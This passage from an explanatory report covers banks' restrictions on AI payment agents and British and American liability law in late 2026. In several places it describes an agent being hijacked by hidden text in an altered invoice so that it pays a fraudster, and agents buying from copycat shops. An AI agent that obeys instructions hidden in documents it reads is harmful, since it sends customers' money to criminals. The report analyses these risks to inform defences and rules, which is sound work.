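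Protection against the altered invoice depends on how broad the agent's permission is. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from broader permission to choose recipients. If the bank only lets the agent pay accounts on a saved list, hidden text can't redirect a payment to any other account. The owner has to spend a few minutes on each new supplier, which is worthwhile for a firm that pays the same 20 suppliers every month. A saved list wouldn't work for a shopping agent, which is useful largely because it finds sellers the customer has never heard of.

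Another weak point is when the customer first connects an agent. Criminals already talk cardholders into letting them register cards in the criminals' digital wallets, and they could try the same with agents. If a victim approved a criminal's agent, every payment it made would have a valid signature.

Asking customers to approve each basket would catch some of these frauds, and most of the Americans in Nuvei's survey wanted to approve each one. But approval only helps if the customer can see something wrong, and the name "Russell & Bromley" beside a pair of loafers at a plausible price would reassure most people.

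### Restrictions from September to November 2026

Banks have been more cautious than the card networks. In late September, six major banks issued a joint warning about shopping agents (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). They worried that agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that agents were spreading faster than consumer protections and industry standards (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

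*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that three large American banks moved in October to restrict outside AI agents' access to customer accounts. JPMorgan Chase said it would block them until it had built its own tools to protect customers, citing "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America limited agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise, and said a person should approve money leaving an account. Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in or carry out transactions, though customers can still give some open banking providers read-only access.

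Limiting agents to read-only access is sensible, since an agent that can only see a balance can't pay a fraudster. The outright bans are harder to enforce. A customer who wants an agent to pay bills can hand over a password in seconds, and has a reason to do so if the bank offers no approved route. The bank then doesn't get the information that the signature schemes would supply.

### What the new terms require of customers

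Banks changed their contracts in November. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that Citi now cautions customers against using outside agents with its online and mobile services and tells them they are responsible for what those agents do on their behalf. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, says the banks leave customers on their own whether an agent makes a mistake or is hacked.

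Citi's earlier terms already covered much of this. Under its *Terms & Conditions*, as they stood in April 2026, the bank considered any access with valid passwords "duly authorized", whoever used them, and customers promised not to let anyone else use their passwords. A customer who gave an agent their password was therefore already in breach of the terms and responsible for the payments it made. The November wording removes any doubt that this applies to software.

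Wells Fargo, by contrast, lets customers connect an outside AI tool but may treat the tool's requests "as if they came directly from you", according to its summary of the new terms, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Customers are responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank can block particular tools. The terms took effect on 24 November, and customers accepted them by continuing to use online banking after that date.

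Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that applied from May, already counted as authorised transactions by a person to whom the customer had delegated access, "including those you did not want or intend". The customer was solely responsible for them unless the law prohibited it. The November summary is milder about AI tools, because "may be treated" leaves the bank room to refund someone. But a customer whose agent had followed a hidden instruction would have to rely on the bank's goodwill or the law for a refund.

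American Express is taking on some of the risk by introducing Agent Purchase Protection, which extends its existing safeguards to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. In exchange, the agent must stay within spending limits and merchant preferences the cardholder has set, and use a token in place of the card number.

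| Company | Outside agents | Losses caused by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | No logins or transactions, some read-only access | Customer responsible |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked until the bank's own tools are ready | Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, has warned customers of a "liability transfer" |
| Bank of America | Limited, with a person approving payments | Still under discussion |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed, but the bank can block tools | Bank may treat requests as the customer's own |
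| American Express | Allowed within signed-off limits | Purchase protection extended to agents |

American Express can afford this partly because it earns a fee on each purchase an agent makes and because the limits keep any single loss small. A bank whose customers give agents access to their current accounts could lose a customer's whole balance in one payment.

### Are banks also guarding their deposits?

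Banks have another reason to dislike agents. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing, and an agent could move it every night to wherever it earns more. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators about this possibility. Albu also reports an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Apollo is an investment firm that competes with banks for savings.

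The $47 billion is an upper limit because it assumes that every dollar moves or that the banks match the rate on all of it, but much of the money belongs to people and businesses who need it for next week's bills. Even a tenth of it would be a large sum. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025, across all banks and all kinds of online crime, and banks refunded only part of that. The three banks could therefore lose more money to agents that work as their owners intend than to hijacked ones.

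Protecting deposits doesn't fully explain the pattern of restrictions, because Wells Fargo, one of the three banks in the estimate, allows outside tools. Bank of America's stated reason, that nobody has settled who is liable, is true. Both motives probably matter. An agent that moves money to a savings account in the customer's own name poses much less fraud risk than one that pays strangers. If banks keep blocking those transfers after they have settled liability and can identify agents reliably, protecting deposits will be the better explanation.

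The bans also cost customers interest. The average US current account pays 0.1%, while the alternatives in the Apollo estimate pay between 3.3% and 5%, a difference of $320 to $490 a year on $10,000. A customer who bore all the losses would still gain on average if the yearly chance of an agent losing the whole sum were below about 3%. Most people wouldn't take that risk with their savings, and nobody yet knows the real odds, but the potential gain explains why some customers share passwords despite the warnings.

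### British law

A British customer who loses money to fraud has two main legal routes to a refund, and RUSI argues that a payment by an agent may fit neither. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a refund if the customer didn't consent to the payment. Because customers can consent in advance without approving each transaction, a bank can argue that the firm in the invoice example consented when it told its agent to settle invoices. The firm can reply that permission to pay a supplier's invoice doesn't cover paying a thief who altered it, and the regulations don't settle the question.

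The reimbursement rule for APP fraud covers businesses as small as this firm, but it defines an APP scam as one in which a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer into sending money. Here the fraudster deceived only the firm's AI agent, and the rule doesn't make clear whether that counts as deceiving the customer.

The classification affects both the firm and the banks. The table assumes a £900 invoice and a bank that deducts the full £100 from APP claims but nothing from claims for unauthorised payments.

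| Classification | Firm recovers | Sending bank pays | Receiving bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | £900 | £900 | £0 |
| APP fraud | £800 | £400 | £400 |
| Neither | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The firm's bank saves £500 if the payment counts as APP fraud instead of unauthorised fraud, and pays nothing if it counts as neither. The bank that held the mule account pays only if it counts as APP fraud. The firm's bank handles the claim first and gains the most from refusing it, so the gap in the rules favours that bank. A regulator has good reason to settle the question before many such claims arrive.

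Parliament or the Treasury could amend the 2017 regulations so that consent doesn't extend to a payment that a fraudster redirected by manipulating an agent. Alternatively, the Payment Systems Regulator, which the government decided in 2025 to merge into the Financial Conduct Authority, could state that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer. The second fix would be quicker, and it would keep the receiving bank liable for half. It would also cover a customer who gave a careless agent unlimited access, so the regulator would have to decide when that amounts to gross negligence. RUSI found on 2 December 2026 that regulation had yet to catch up. Whichever rule applies, a credit card would protect a shopper better than a transfer, because the card issuer is normally liable alongside the seller for purchases of more than £100.

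### American law

In the United States the central question is whether giving an agent access to an account counts as authorising what it does. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a law firm's note for banks, warns that they may unwittingly bear the risk that agents get transactions wrong. Regulation E requires banks to correct unauthorised transfers and also "incorrect" ones. A customer might argue that an order the agent garbled is incorrect in this sense, and the bank would answer that it carried out exactly the instruction it received.

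Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. But if the consumer gave someone a card, password or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, this holds even if the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, so a customer who lends a nephew a card to buy milk has to pay if he buys a television with it.

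Banks can argue that giving an AI agent a password is like giving it to a nephew. The customer would then bear the loss if a hidden instruction led the agent to make a payment, even one clearly against the customer's wishes.

Customers have at least two replies. The first is that the exception applies to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could say that the customer gave access to the agent's developer, which is an organisation, but the developer didn't choose to pay the fraudster. The second, stronger reply is that the fraudster started the transfer by hijacking the agent, and the customer never gave the fraudster access. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the customer's access details through fraud. A court would have to decide whether controlling an agent through hidden text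 is close enough to stealing the password it holds.

This reply is much weaker when the agent buys from a copycat shop. The agent did what the customer asked but chose the wrong shop, so the payment resembles an ordinary scam, for which American banks rarely have to refund a transfer. A credit card again gives the buyer more protection, because federal law lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that never arrive.

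The banks' new terms can't settle these questions on their own. The statute behind Regulation E prohibits consumers from signing away their rights under it, and the regulation's commentary prevents banks from raising a customer's liability by contract. If a court found that a hijacked agent's payment was unauthorised, Citi's clause on responsibility wouldn't defeat a consumer's claim. Wells Fargo acknowledges this limit by including the words "unless prohibited by applicable law" in its clause on delegates. The terms could still reduce the number of claims, since many customers who read that they are responsible won't file one.

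Small businesses have less protection than consumers because Regulation E covers only consumers. State commercial law usually puts the loss on a business if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure, and Citi has its customers confirm in advance that its procedures meet that standard. An American firm in the same position as the one with the altered invoice would probably get no refund from its bank.

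### Regulators, bankers and consumer advocates

Albu reports that US officials privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in October and thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable for errors. Bank executives had also contacted the Federal Reserve, which declined to comment. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), by 7 December US regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' policies on liability for agents treat customers unfairly. These positions are compatible, because a regulator can approve of a bank that blocks an unvetted agent and still object to one that lets the agent in and leaves the customer with the loss.

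Neither signal is a rule, and courts may act before one is written. Financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Parts of the banking industry see benefits in agents. A white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for American retail banks, presents them as a source of risk but also as a way to save customers time and improve their finances. The paper followed a roundtable that included technology firms, regulators and consumer advocates. Banks also worry about being left behind. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, a consultant at Capco warns that customers may start opening their AI agent instead of their banking app. Coinbase and Robinhood are already opening their platforms to agents.

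The Consumer Federation of America objects that American scam victims depend on a provider's goodwill for refunds. If courts decide that a hijacked agent's payments are authorised, the agent's users will also depend on that goodwill, despite never having been deceived themselves.

The agent's developer would bear little of the loss under any of these legal arguments. If losses should fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply, the developer is a strong candidate in the invoice case, because one improvement to the agent protects every customer who uses it. The developer is a weaker candidate for losses to copycat shops and mule accounts, which card networks and receiving banks are better placed to find. British and American payment law mostly divides losses among customers, banks and merchants, so a customer seeking compensation from a developer would normally have to rely on the developer's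 terms or sue.
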